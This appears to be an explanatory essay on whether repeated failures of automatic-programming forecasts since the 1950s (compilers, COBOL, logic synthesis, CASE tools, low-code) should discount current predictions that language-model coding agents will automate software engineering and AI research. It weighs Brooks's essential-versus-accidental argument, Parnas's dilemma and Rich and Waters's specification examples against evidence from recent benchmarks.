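# Whether past failures of automatic-programming forecasts should discount current AI coding predictions

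## What was promised as automatic programming and what is forecast now

Automatic programming means having a machine write a computer program from a description of what is wanted. Computer scientists have worked on it since the early 1950s, and in most decades since then some of them, along with vendors and journalists, have announced that people would soon no longer need to write programs, but programmers are still at work. The new forecasts concern language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code to predict how a text continues. These systems can answer a request in ordinary English with a working program, and some forecasters expect them to take over software engineering within a few years and AI research after that. Whether the earlier disappointments are a reason to doubt these forecasts depends a good deal on what people promised in each period.

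The term "automatic programming" has never had a stable meaning. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that to many programmers in 1954 it meant little more than replacing numbers with short mnemonic codes and named storage locations. Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, noted that people had applied the term to early compilers, and wanted either a narrower definition or a set of criteria for judging such systems, which he thought extremely hard to find. By the time Rich and Waters (1992) called the goal "a moving target" in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, nobody would have used the term for a compiler. Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues (2023), in *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*, quote David Parnas's view that the phrase was always a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one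 then in use. Once a tool worked, people stopped calling it automatic programming, so the record has tended to retain the failures but not the successes.

### Formal and informal specifications

Rich and Waters gave the example of a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager writes a brief, vague requirement, which an accounting expert expands into a detailed one in accounting terms. A systems analyst translates that into a specification, which states in programming terms what the program must do but not how, and a programmer writes the code. A machine could take over at any of these stages. A compiler takes over near the end, from a text that already fixes the steps of the computation. In the popular promise, which Rich and Waters called the "cocktail party" description, the machine works directly from a short requirement written by the end user, and there is no more programming.

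Researchers who wanted the machine to work from a higher-level description mostly asked for a formal specification, written in logic or another notation with exact rules of meaning. People usually give each other informal specifications, which are written in ordinary language, are incomplete, ambiguous or partly wrong, and rely on the reader to fill the gaps. Rich and Waters gave the example of a function that reads a string of characters and returns the value of the octal (base-eight) number in it, or −1 if the string contains no such number. Their description doesn't specify what should happen when the number is too large for the machine to store, or whether a minus sign may precede the number. A competent programmer will rule out the minus sign, because otherwise a result of −1 could mean either that the string contains the number −1 or that it contains no number.

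### The waves

A wave, in what follows, is one historical period of enthusiasm for a technique that people expected to replace most programming.

The first programmers connected physical circuits for each calculation, and their successors entered binary code by flipping switches, according to O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It*. In the 1950s, assemblers began translating mnemonic codes into the machine's numeric instructions, and compilers began turning a single formula into many instructions. IBM (1954) announced that its FORTRAN system would accept mathematical notation, produce a fast program for the IBM 704 computer, and "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus, who led the project, wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, which would make specialist coders unnecessary. He remembered "visionaries" who made larger claims, crediting their own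 systems with an almost human grasp of the user's language and needs, although those systems performed clerical tasks and were hard to use. A committee designed COBOL in 1959 and 1960 to bring automatic programming to business, with statements close enough to English that a manager might read or even write them, according to Gorelik (2026), in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*.

From the late 1960s researchers tried to derive programs from logic. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, explain the method. The user writes a formula of the form

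∀x ∃z R(x, z)

which means that for every input x there is an output z standing in the relation R to it. The system then looks for a constructive proof, one that shows how to find z, and the steps of the proof become the program. Suppose the program must test whether a number n is less than or equal to every member of a list. For an empty list the claim holds trivially, so the program returns "true". For any other list the program compares n with the first member, returns "false" if n is greater, and otherwise runs the same test on the rest of the list. Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, described a related system, DEDALUS, which rewrote a specification step by step under fixed rules until a program came out. From the mid-1970s other groups stored knowledge of programming techniques for the machine to draw on. All this would have spared people the work of turning a specification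 into code, but somebody still had to write the specification.

Fourth-generation languages got their name around 1981, when James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. Users typed a short statement of the report or data they wanted, or picked options from menus, and the tool generated the program. Business staff were meant to do this themselves, without application programmers.

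In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort costing about ¥57 billion, to build machines that could reason in logic and converse in near-natural language. The project was tied to logic programming. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the hope that a user would state how inputs and outputs relate, and the interpreter would take over the programmer's job of working out how to get from one to the other.

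Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools followed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Turkovic (2026) recalls that users were to model an entire system in diagrams and specifications, and the tools would generate the complete application. Designers would still have had work, but few people would have written code by hand. In the 1990s, people also hoped that developers would assemble software from repositories of finished components. Mohammadi and colleagues report that government agencies set up such repositories, but nobody used them.

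From about 2000, model-driven tools again generated code from diagrams, now drawn in stricter notations, while low-code platforms let users assemble applications from ready-made pages. Vendors pitched low-code to office staff who would otherwise have waited for a professional developer. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) includes low-code as a form of automatic programming and mentions that Oracle was considering generating new software with Apex, its own low-code platform, instead of writing it in Java.

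Language models trained on code reached working programmers with GitHub Copilot in 2021. They take an informal specification as input. In 1992 Rich and Waters had judged conversation in natural language to be far beyond the abilities of AI, and Lyu and colleagues know of no earlier period in which people widely used code generated from natural-language specifications. At first the models produced fragments of code, which the programmer pasted into a file. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and corrects its work over many steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its agents in *When AI builds itself* as running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. It is now professional software engineers who are expected to stop programming.

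### Four predictions

People who say that computers will soon program themselves may mean any of several things, and these can come true separately.

The most modest prediction is that machines will write most code. By one count, compilers fulfilled it long ago. IBM estimated that a hand-coded program usually contained at least 5 times, and sometimes 20 times, as many characters as the same problem stated in FORTRAN, so a person would usually write at most a fifth as much text and the machine would supply the rest. If only code in modern high-level languages counts, the prediction came true much more recently, at least at some firms. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Montoro points out that Anthropic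 does not define a "contribution" or say how much of the generated code is used without human changes.

A much larger claim is that machines will do all of software engineering, including finding out what users need, choosing a design, testing the result and maintaining it for years. IBM's promise in 1954 was narrower. It divided the cost of solving a typical problem into four roughly equal parts: analysis and programming, staff time for coding and debugging, machine time for debugging, and machine time for the final run. FORTRAN was meant to eliminate the middle two. Hopper (1955), in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, likewise listed analysis as the first of six stages in any problem and said the computer could not help with it. Ambitions had grown by 1985, when Balzer argued in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* that automatic programming needs a way to acquire the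 specification as well as an automatic compiler. Anthropic's description of its own engineering falls somewhere between Hopper's view and Balzer's. Anthropic says its staff can give Claude an underspecified problem and let it find the method, but that Claude remains well behind people in judging which goals to pursue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

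The prediction that programmers will lose their jobs does not follow from either of the claims about capability, because customers may order more software when it gets cheaper. Rich and Waters expected this, and thought that most of the gain from better tools would go into building larger systems. Willison (2026) quotes a similar point from D. Richard Hipp, the creator of the SQLite database. Firms used to pay COBOL programmers to write code that searched large data sets. SQL, a language for querying databases, then generated that code from a very simple specification, and the programmers stayed on in a somewhat different job. But programmers can also lose jobs to a tool that is far from doing the whole job. If it doubles each engineer's output while demand stays flat, employers need half as many engineers.

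The prediction with the most at stake today is that AI will automate AI research, until a system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not reached that point. It separates the engineering of a model (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) from the research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing which ideas to try next). A machine could master the engineering and still be poor at the research. Anthropic has still begun to publish figures that combine the two. Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Europa Press (2026), in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, also quoted a statement in the company's November filing that it might imminently reach its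 own threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" attributable to AI. Anthropic based that statement on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models, not on how current ones perform.

### The question

Given the record, should someone who hears one of these predictions now believe it less, and by how much?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the predicted outcome occurred. Forecasters take the outside view when they rely on the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they rely on the details of the present case, such as what coding agents can do and how fast they are improving. Discounting a forecast means lowering its probability or delaying its date because similar forecasts failed. For example, someone who would otherwise give a prediction a 50% chance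 of coming true by 2030 might lower it to 30%, or keep it at 50% and move the date to 2035.

The rate at which past forecasts came true differs by prediction. It is zero for the prediction that programmers will disappear, because the occupation outlasted every wave of automatic programming before language models. It is higher for the prediction that machines will write most code, because compilers did take over most of the writing by IBM's measure. The earlier waves offer hardly any direct cases for the automation of AI research, because the makers of compilers, fourth-generation languages and CASE tools were trying to produce scientific and business programs.

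Those who favour discounting current predictions argue that enthusiasts have repeatedly mistaken writing code for the whole job and are probably doing so again. Their opponents answer that the earlier failures are a poor guide, because language models can work from informal specifications and the earlier tools failed because they could not. A third view, close to Gorelik's, is that the history is better evidence about employment than about what machines can do, since each wave automated one layer of the work and people moved to the layer above it.

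## The case for discounting today's predictions

The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. Since the 1950s, people have repeatedly expected a new technique to take over most programming.
2. The techniques that caught on helped programmers but did not replace them.
3. The disappointments had one main cause. The hard part of software is working out in detail what it must do, and the tools left that part to people.
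4. Language models leave it to people too.

If all four claims hold, forecasts that language models will soon automate software engineering deserve a discount. The history alone is weak evidence, because a run of failures can end. The argument depends mostly on the claim about what caused the failures. The number of past failures matters less than whether the obstacle that stopped COBOL and CASE tools still exists and could stop language models too.

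Schwab (2025), in *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969*, argues that typing and syntax can't have been the obstacle to replacing developers, because companies still needed programmers after COBOL made the syntax readable and CASE tools removed much of the typing. Schwab's example is a shop that takes orders. The program should check the stock, work out the shipping, take the payment and send a confirmation email, which sounds simple, but somebody has to decide what happens when another order has temporarily reserved the last item, how often to retry if the email service is down, and how to prevent duplicate orders. Business analysts who tried COBOL and people who drew CASE diagrams had to settle questions like these, and Schwab expects that people who write prompts will too.

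The claim that these waves fell short for a common reason, the difficulty of deciding what to build, fits COBOL and CASE well but the others only in part. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, logic programming failed in industry because its main language, Prolog, had limited means of representing data. Programmers could not express most problems in it, and its interpreters could not handle most of the problems that programmers did express. Repositories of finished components went unused partly because a component seldom did exactly what a project needed, but also because programmers distrusted code from strangers and each component assumed a particular overall design.

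### Parnas's dilemma

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. With his resignation he submitted eight short essays on why nobody could build trustworthy software for it, which appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). In one of them, he considers whether automatic programming could solve the problem.

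The oldest paper Parnas knew on automatic programming dated from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape. In it, Saul Gorn asked whether it was feasible and answered that it was. Gorn meant an assembler, which would punch the right holes when the programmer wrote a code such as CLA. That assembler and the compilers that followed it led Parnas to remark that "automatic programming" was always a euphemism for a higher-level language.

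On that reading, automatic programming is obviously feasible, and the remaining question is how much it helps. Parnas answered with a dilemma. If a specification describes an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step method, then whoever writes it is already programming, and little has changed. If it doesn't, the machine has to find a method, and the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient".

For example, an algorithmic specification for sorting a list of numbers might give the steps: find the smallest number, put it first, and repeat with the rest. A nonalgorithmic one describes only the result, which is the same numbers in ascending order. A machine with no sorting method could produce that result by trying every possible order until it found the right one, but ten numbers have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

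Parnas expected no drastic improvement in reliability "unless we move to nonalgorithmic specifications". Even then, he thought the effect on reliability was not yet clear, because people make mistakes in nonalgorithmic specifications just as they do in algorithms. For missile defence, nobody even had the information to write a trustworthy specification.

Parnas's charge of inefficiency, which he made about systems with limited computing capacity and strict deadlines, doesn't apply to a machine that can find as many sorting methods as a programmer can. His warning about mistakes applies however good the machine is at finding methods. In another of the essays, he wrote that engineers know how to write complete and precise requirements but often can't make the necessary decisions until they have a system to play with. They find it easy only if they have built a similar system before.

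In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez used the other half of the dilemma as an argument against coding agents. OpenAI had published a specification for Symphony, a program that coordinates coding agents, and invited readers to have an agent build it in any language. Gonzalez found that the specification lists database fields and gives the exact formula for the delay after a failure, which starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time up to five minutes. Some passages are code in a generic notation. Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell, and the resulting program had several bugs. Even after the error messages were gone, the program made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

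One attempt in March 2026 is weak evidence of how often agents fail. The document's length is more interesting, at one-sixth that of OpenAI's implementation. Gonzalez considers that long for a specification, but FORTRAN offered a similar saving over hand-coded programs, and it proved very useful. If detailed specifications are one more higher-level language, as Parnas would have said, they may still save a lot of work. Gonzalez would reply that a shorter text isn't necessarily quicker to write, because a good specification takes harder thought than the code.

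### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, tried to put a limit on what any new tool could achieve. He distinguished the essential difficulty of working out what the software must be, including its data, its algorithms and how they fit together, from the accidental difficulty of expressing all this in a particular language on a particular machine. "Accidental" is used in Aristotle's sense, meaning not part of the nature of software, rather than due to chance. Reserving and releasing memory by hand is an accidental difficulty, since many languages now do it automatically.

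Brooks named four properties that make the essential part hard:

- **Complexity.** No two parts of a program are alike, because programmers merge any that are. A bigger program therefore has more different parts, and the ways they interact multiply faster than the parts do.
- **Conformity.** Software has to fit institutions and other systems that differ from one another only because different people designed them.
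- **Changeability.** Users find new uses for successful software and want it extended, and it usually outlives the machine it was written for.
- **Invisibility.** An architect can draw a floor plan, but a program has no shape in space. Its flow of control, its flow of data and its dependencies each need a different diagram.

Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had all removed accidental difficulty. High-level languages freed programmers from dealing with the machine's bits and registers, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing shortened the wait for the computer's response, so programmers no longer forgot what they were doing. Gains of this kind eventually run out. Once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, for example, people don't notice further improvement.

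The limit follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of a job that is accidental. A tool that removes all of it leaves a share of 1 − *a*, so the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

| Accidental share of the work | Hours left of a 100-hour job | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |

A tenfold gain therefore requires accidental work to make up at least nine-tenths of the total, and Brooks doubted that it did. He predicted that no single development would bring such a gain within a decade. Tools that speed up accidental work without eliminating it achieve less than the table shows. If accidental work takes 80 of the 100 hours and a tool does it ten times as fast, 28 hours remain, and the gain is about 3.6 times.

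Brooks's limit depends on his stated belief that conceptual work had come to take most of the time. He did not measure the accidental share. Dan Luu, who rejects the whole approach in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, reads him as claiming that at least half of the complexity is essential, and therefore that all future technology combined could at most double productivity.

Working programmers still use the argument. Jorge Arango repeats in *after forty years still no silver bullet* (2026) that the challenge is design, not implementation. James Bennett, who builds web applications, applies the arithmetic to language models in *Let's talk about LLMs*, and would be surprised if many mature fields had even a doubling left to gain. He cites a scheduling rule from Brooks's earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, that coding takes one-sixth of the time on a software task. Under that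 rule, a model that wrote all the code instantly would make the task only 1.2 times as fast. Bennett also borrows an example from the head of the company Tailscale. If Claude writes a change in 3 minutes instead of 30, and a colleague still takes five hours to review it, the total falls from 330 minutes to 303.

Bennett cites a 2026 report from CircleCI, a company that tests and delivers other firms' code changes. Most teams in the report saw little or no increase in overall output. The success rate for changes to the main version of a program fell to 70.8%, the lowest in over five years; CircleCI recommends 90%. These figures fit the view that checking and integrating code are now the bottleneck. But they reflect the models and working habits of early 2026 and before, and it is hard to tell from them whether a team has yet to adapt its reviews to a new tool or never can.

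The arithmetic also assumes that the tool doesn't reduce the essential work. If half of a job is accidental, and a model removes that half and halves the essential work, the job goes four times as fast. The limit on the speedup keeps rising as the model does more of the essential work. O'Reilly's *the mythical agent month* describes coding agents as probably the most powerful tool ever against accidental complexity, which is a large claim but consistent with Brooks's argument.

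Brooks had a separate reason to think machines would not take on the essential part. In 1986, programs could generate other programs from a plain statement of the problem in a few areas, such as sorting and some differential equations. Those problems had few parameters and many known methods of solution, and long analysis had produced explicit rules for choosing among the methods. Brooks found it hard to imagine how anyone could extend this to ordinary software. That was a judgement about the techniques he knew, and the arithmetic is not evidence for it.

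### The argument from complexity theory

In *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, Hüttel (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that theorems about computation make the end of programming unlikely. He was answering Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who wrote in January 2023 that programming would become obsolete as AI systems replaced most software and generated the rest. The theorems concern complexity, the amount of time and memory a problem requires. They do not show that any task is uncomputable, meaning impossible for any machine.

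Program synthesis is the task of finding a program that satisfies a given specification. Hüttel begins with a very simple version, set in the simply typed λ-calculus. In this minimal programming language, every program has a type that records what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. The type serves as the specification, and the question is whether any program has that type. In 1979 Richard Statman proved this question PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the input. Most researchers believe that every method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case, so a specification of size *n* may need around 2ⁿ steps. For *n* = 100, that many steps would take about 40 trillion years on a computer that performs a billion a second.

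Hüttel argues that English specifications are at least as hard to handle as formal ones, and that they are also ambiguous. Apart from their notation, formal specification languages are small parts of English, so any method that could handle all English specifications could also handle the formal ones.

The problem with this argument is that the theorems apply to human programmers as much as to machines. Humans have no known way around exponential time either, yet they produce software every day without solving the general problem. Most of the programs people want resemble existing ones, and programmers usually test their code instead of proving it correct. When a requirement proves too hard, they ask for a different one. The theorems don't prevent a machine from working the same way. Exponential time is also a worst case, which may seldom arise. Hüttel himself lists the Hindley–Milner type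 system among the methods that sometimes need unreasonable resources, yet programmers routinely use languages that rely on it, such as Haskell.

Hüttel restricts his claim to generating *correct* code. He could answer that people don't reliably write correct code either, and he does call program correctness an unsolved problem. But a company deciding whether to replace a programmer will compare the machine's errors with the programmer's, and the theorems have no bearing on which makes more.

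Researchers have since tested language models on the strict version of the task, which requires both a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which used three languages for writing such proofs, models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The paper attributes the low Lean score mostly to training that had concentrated on mathematical theorems instead of code. If that is right, the models lacked practice, which more training can remedy. *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models* (2026), a conference tutorial from Hüttel's own field, says the models "fundamentally remodeled the landscape" of program synthesis.

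Larger programs are harder. *Vero* (2026) consists of 43 multi-module Lean projects adapted from real code repositories. The strongest agent satisfied over 80% of the individual specifications but failed to keep a whole repository consistent and working. It did not discover the invariants (conditions that must always hold) that different parts of a project share. This failure looks more like Brooks's complexity, which comes from the way parts interact, than like Hüttel's exponential search. Parnas's warning also applies here. Formal checks can establish that a specification can be satisfied, but not that it is complete or describes what anyone wanted, so people reviewed every specification in *Vero* by hand.

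### Whether language models leave the obstacle in place

*The Premature Obituary of Programming* (Yellin, 2023) is the best-known reply to predictions like Welsh's, though it does not mention him. It discusses Codex and AlphaCode, early systems that generated many candidate programs and discarded those that failed tests. Yellin argued that such systems learn from existing code and so can't write programs for new kinds of machines, programming frameworks or real-world problems. He warned that if they came to write most code, the stock of examples would also become less varied. He added that programs tolerate flaws less well than essays do, because one misplaced character can ruin a program.

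Several of these objections apply less to a coding agent, which can read the manual of an unfamiliar framework, run its program, see the error and fix the wrong character. Yellin himself recommended that developers combine the models with tests and bug-finding tools and feed the results back to the models. His point about specifications depends less on the systems of the time. His example is a program that checks the software on every server and installs a new version wherever the server's configuration allows it. No short list of inputs and outputs captures that request, and writing the tests may itself require programming. He expected language models to turn out like model-driven development, which never lived up to its publicity but proved useful in some areas.

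Mohammadi and colleagues see the obstacle as the gaps between what users need, what they mean, what they write and what the model understands. They argue that generated code has "no impact" on specifying a program or verifying that it meets the specification, which they consider the two most stubborn problems in software engineering. They think a prompt can be complete only if the program is small or is a variation on a standard product, where most of the requirements need not be stated. They compare the right attitude to that of the grandmother in a 1947 Norman Rockwell painting of a family travelling to a lake and home again. Everyone else sets out excited and returns subdued, but her expression does not change. So far, they write, her scepticism has been the more rational attitude, because most trends brought modest changes. Kang (2024), in *tl;dr*, takes a similar but more cheerful view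 of the past, arguing that software engineering has regularly absorbed radical new offerings from AI and will find uses for this one.

The grandmother would have been wrong about compilers, if Brooks is right that they multiplied productivity by five. Someone who is never impressed will dismiss real changes along with disappointments, so we can't tell from her record which of these language models will be. Mohammadi and colleagues partly concede this. They note that some leading universities have already changed how they teach programming, which may mean the excitement is partly justified this time. But they add that success with classroom exercises doesn't necessarily carry over to large industrial systems.

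Bennett makes a narrower argument, based only on the last few years. When a study finds little benefit from language models, their advocates often reply that the newest model is the revolutionary one. Bennett argues that they must have been wrong every previous time they said this, or they would not need to say it again, so he sees no reason to believe them now. This is a good reason to distrust the advocates, but it is weaker evidence about the models, because a technology that improves steadily towards some threshold will attract many premature announcements before a correct one. Bennett says he would be proved wrong by tools that consistently make software development at least ten times as productive and write nearly all the code. He thinks that would take a breakthrough against essential difficulty.

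Dave Thomas's *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* bases its version of the argument on organisations that tried to work from specifications alone. From the 1970s, many divided projects into phases, each turning the previous phase's document into a more detailed one, with the code written near the end. Small errors at the start grew at every step. In 1995 the Standish Group, a research firm, reported that almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and within budget. Thomas attributes the failures to people not knowing what they want. He says that projects succeeded when developers quietly broke the rules, ignored plainly wrong instructions and talked to each other. He fears that companies that replace those developers with AI will get software that follows their instructions even where they are wrong.

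This is the most persuasive form of the case because it identifies work that programmers do and that a better code generator would not automatically do. It does not establish that only people can do that work. Faster code generation may also help with the problem Thomas describes. Brooks thought clients could not specify modern software correctly before they had tried some versions of it, and he counted rapid prototyping among the few promising attacks on essential difficulty. If an agent can build a version in an hour, the client can try many more of them. Somebody still has to notice what is wrong with each version and work out what the client meant, which Thomas says good developers do using their experience, intuition and communication skills.

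## The case that language models differ in kind

People who trust today's forecasts can accept most of this history. Earlier tools did leave it to people to decide what the software must do. But the researchers who worked on automatic programming wrote that this was mostly because of what their machines lacked. The machines had no information about the user's business, could not hold a conversation, and had no sensible way to fill in what a short request left out. If language models have overcome these limits, the last of the sceptic's four premises is false, and failures caused by those limits are weak evidence about the new systems.

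Rich and Waters's objections to popular ideas about automatic programming, published in 1988 and expanded in 1992, are the best checklist for judging whether language models differ in kind. The two drew on their own system at MIT, the Programmer's Apprentice. They wanted automatic programming to succeed and were explaining what that would take.

### What a brief request requires

A brief request works only if the person receiving it knows the subject at least as well as the person making it. In Rich and Waters's example of the accounting system, the manager can be vague because an accounting expert reads the request, and even the programmer who writes the code needs to know some accounting. A machine that took brief requests from anybody would have to be an expert in every field that uses software. In 1992 Rich and Waters saw no sign that AI was close to this "superhuman performance". Designers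 of real systems compromised instead. Very high-level languages served programmers rather than end users, program generators served end users but only in one narrow field, and assistants such as the Programmer's Apprentice left part of the work to a programmer.

The machine would need less expertise if users could write down every requirement, but Rich and Waters thought they never could. People who think complete requirements are possible often compare them to legal contracts. Rich and Waters replied that a contract works only when both sides act in good faith, because someone can always cheat while following its exact wording.

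Rich and Waters use the example of a cash machine. A withdrawal is easy to describe: the customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount, and the machine dispenses the cash. Taken literally, this description doesn't even require the machine to check the customer's balance. They list many other gaps, including the layout of every screen and receipt and how a customer with several accounts picks one. Somebody must also decide where the bank keeps the correct passwords, how to protect them from its own staff, how fast the machine must respond, and what to do about a card that a thief has tampered with. A complete requirement would also list every possible error in the customer's typing, the machine, the bank's central computer and the lines between them, with the right response to each. The bank also wants the program to be efficient, readable, cheap and ready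 soon. These goals conflict, and the bank can hardly say in advance how much of one it would give up for another.

A programmer who has worked for a bank fills most of these gaps without asking. Rich and Waters concluded that a machine must also make reasonable assumptions about whatever the user left out, instead of doing the minimum that satisfies the text. Deriving programs from logic did not help with this, because a theorem prover searches for any proof that works, and nothing steers it towards one that corresponds to an efficient program.

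Even a well-informed programmer has to consult users, who often begin with only a vague idea of what they want and change their minds later. Users also want advice, for example when a slight change to the request would allow a much faster program. Rich and Waters therefore described programming as a continual dialogue, in which the machine has to explain its assumptions so that the user can correct them. Natural language would suit such a dialogue, but they judged machine conversation to be far out of reach, so it was not a major topic in the research of the time.

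### The gaps in a two-sentence description

Rich and Waters's octal-number function returns −1 when it finds no number. Their English description calls it a recognizer for an octal number, with or without blanks around it, and specifies that it should return the number's "decimal value". For the string "132", that value is 1 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 2, or 90. To understand the description, the reader has to know that a recognizer tests whether a text has a certain form, and that "380" fails because octal has no digit 8.

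| Question | How a programmer might settle it |
|---|---|
| Is the "decimal value" a number, or a string of decimal digits? | A number, since other parts of the program will probably calculate with it |
| May a minus sign come first? | No, because −1 is the signal for failure |
| Does "2.6" count? | No, because nothing suggests fractions |
| Do two numbers count, as in "12 34"? | No, because the description mentions one number, with blanks only around it |
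| What if the number is too large to store? | The description gives no clue |

A good reader can't tell from the text how the function should handle numbers that are too large. On a machine whose largest integer is 32,767, octal 100000 (32,768) is already too large. Rich and Waters's own Pascal program lets the calculation overflow. In a dialogue they imagined, the system points out the limit, and the user replies that the function should return −1 on overflow. Later the user asks the function to accept a minus sign, and the system warns that −1 will no longer reliably signal failure. But the user's answer about overflow had settled one question while creating an ambiguity that the system doesn't mention, because −1 could then mean either that the string contains no number or that the number is too big.

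Rich and Waters also wrote the specification in logic, which defines exactly which strings are valid, but they admitted that a reader can't easily see that the formula yields the right value. A list of six inputs with their correct outputs is much easier to read, but it doesn't specify how to handle a plus sign, a leading zero or a letter, and the reader has to guess that the digits are octal.

### Building the knowledge by hand

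Some researchers had already tried to make machines work from informal specifications. Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977), in *Informality in Program Specifications*, reported that people who write real specifications leave out whatever a reader can recover from the context. A formal version has to spell out every object and action, and the researchers thought this bookkeeping distracted people from the content and caused mistakes. They built a prototype to fill in the missing details.

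One of the prototype's tests came from a manual for a system that distributes incoming messages to offices. The manual contains a rule to replace all line feeds (the characters that end a line) with spaces, but doesn't specify where. The prototype inferred from the context that the rule applied to the text of the message, and it turned the plural "line feeds" into a loop over every line feed. To fill a gap, it chose the most likely completion, ran the unfinished program on symbols instead of real data, and checked the result against general rules, such as that the program must be able to take either branch of a condition. If the program broke a rule, the prototype went back and tried another completion.

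The example required about 61 such decisions, including 22 incomplete references and 18 missing operands (the things an action applies to). The prototype got all but one right. It sent the offices the edited message, without punctuation, instead of the original, because it could not represent an object's state before a change. In another test, on the schedule of a satellite channel, it revealed that the source document never explained how to calculate the length of a transmission.

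The prototype's results were impressive, but they took a lot of preparation. Balzer and colleagues bracketed the phrases of the English text so that the program would not have to work out the grammar. New examples kept exposing problems, and the researchers added a capability each time. The prototype also needed a description of the objects in each field, which they called arduous and error-prone to construct.

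Barstow's 1984 paper *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* reached a similar conclusion from programs that the oil-services company Schlumberger used to interpret measurements from wells. In a typical program, only about a quarter of the calculating code did the main calculation. The rest dealt with special situations, such as a result above 100%. One problem gave seven equations in seven unknowns, which algebra could solve directly. But two of the equations are only rough approximations, so a specialist would first work out the composition of the rock from the more reliable measurements. Specialists don't explain such things to each other. A machine that knew only mathematics and programming would write code that ran properly but gave poor answers.

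Barstow's group built a system that turned a specialist's equations into a working program in seconds or minutes, a task that would have taken the specialist hours or days. Few people used it. It accepted equations but not other things its users needed to express, such as sequences of steps and conditions. Barstow concluded that an automatic programming system for ordinary users would have to be specific to one field, which meant that somebody would have to collect the knowledge again for each new field.

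In *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, Shrobe, Katz and Davis (2015) looked back on the MIT project, which Shrobe had helped to start, and called its original idea "wildly optimistic". Its builders had needed a way to represent the standard patterns of programming, an analysis of how each one works, and a method of recognising them in code. A new prototype still had to ask its user what an imager was (an input device that produces images). But Shrobe, Katz and Davis also suggested that machine learning might fill at least part of the knowledge base automatically, by extracting common patterns from code that programmers had put online.

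### What training changes

Training a language model does this on a far larger scale, and for ordinary text as well as code. To predict how the code for a cash withdrawal continues, a model has to give a high probability to whatever programmers usually write there, such as a check of the balance, even if the comment above the code mentions only the cash. The model then defaults to these common choices when a request is vague. The training text also covers accounting, geology and thousands of other subjects, so nobody has to build the separate knowledge base that Barstow expected each subject to need. Parnas had allowed for roughly this kind of exception, since he thought specifications that don't describe a method might bring a drastic improvement.

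*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) reports an early demonstration in which models were asked to write Python functions from a short description, usually one sentence, and three tests. The models had learned Python's grammar from their training data, so nobody had to program it in. In a separate experiment on dialogue, short hints from a person raised the success rate from 30% to 65% over four turns. The models generally could not predict a program's output, which Austin and colleagues took as a sign of how little the models understood.

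A coding agent can work around that weakness by running the program. If its octal function returns 24 for "380", a test shows the mistake and the agent can correct the code. Balzer and colleagues' prototype also checked its work, but mainly against general rules about what makes a program well formed. Running the code is a much stricter check when somebody knows the right answer. It helps little when the input number is too large, because the agent can't learn from running the program what the user would have wanted it to do.

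Models' defaults fill some gaps better than others. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern is still to be expected, because models learn from data that contains many examples of what most people want most of the time and fewer of what one person wants in an unusual situation. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the everyday example of someone at a medical appointment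 who asks for Do Not Disturb but may still want calls from emergency contacts.

The change is large by Rich and Waters's checklist. Machines now converse in natural language and have broad knowledge of most fields people write about. They don't automatically know what nobody has written down, such as why one company's warehouse counts returned goods separately. A new employee wouldn't know that either, but would probably hear about it within a few weeks.

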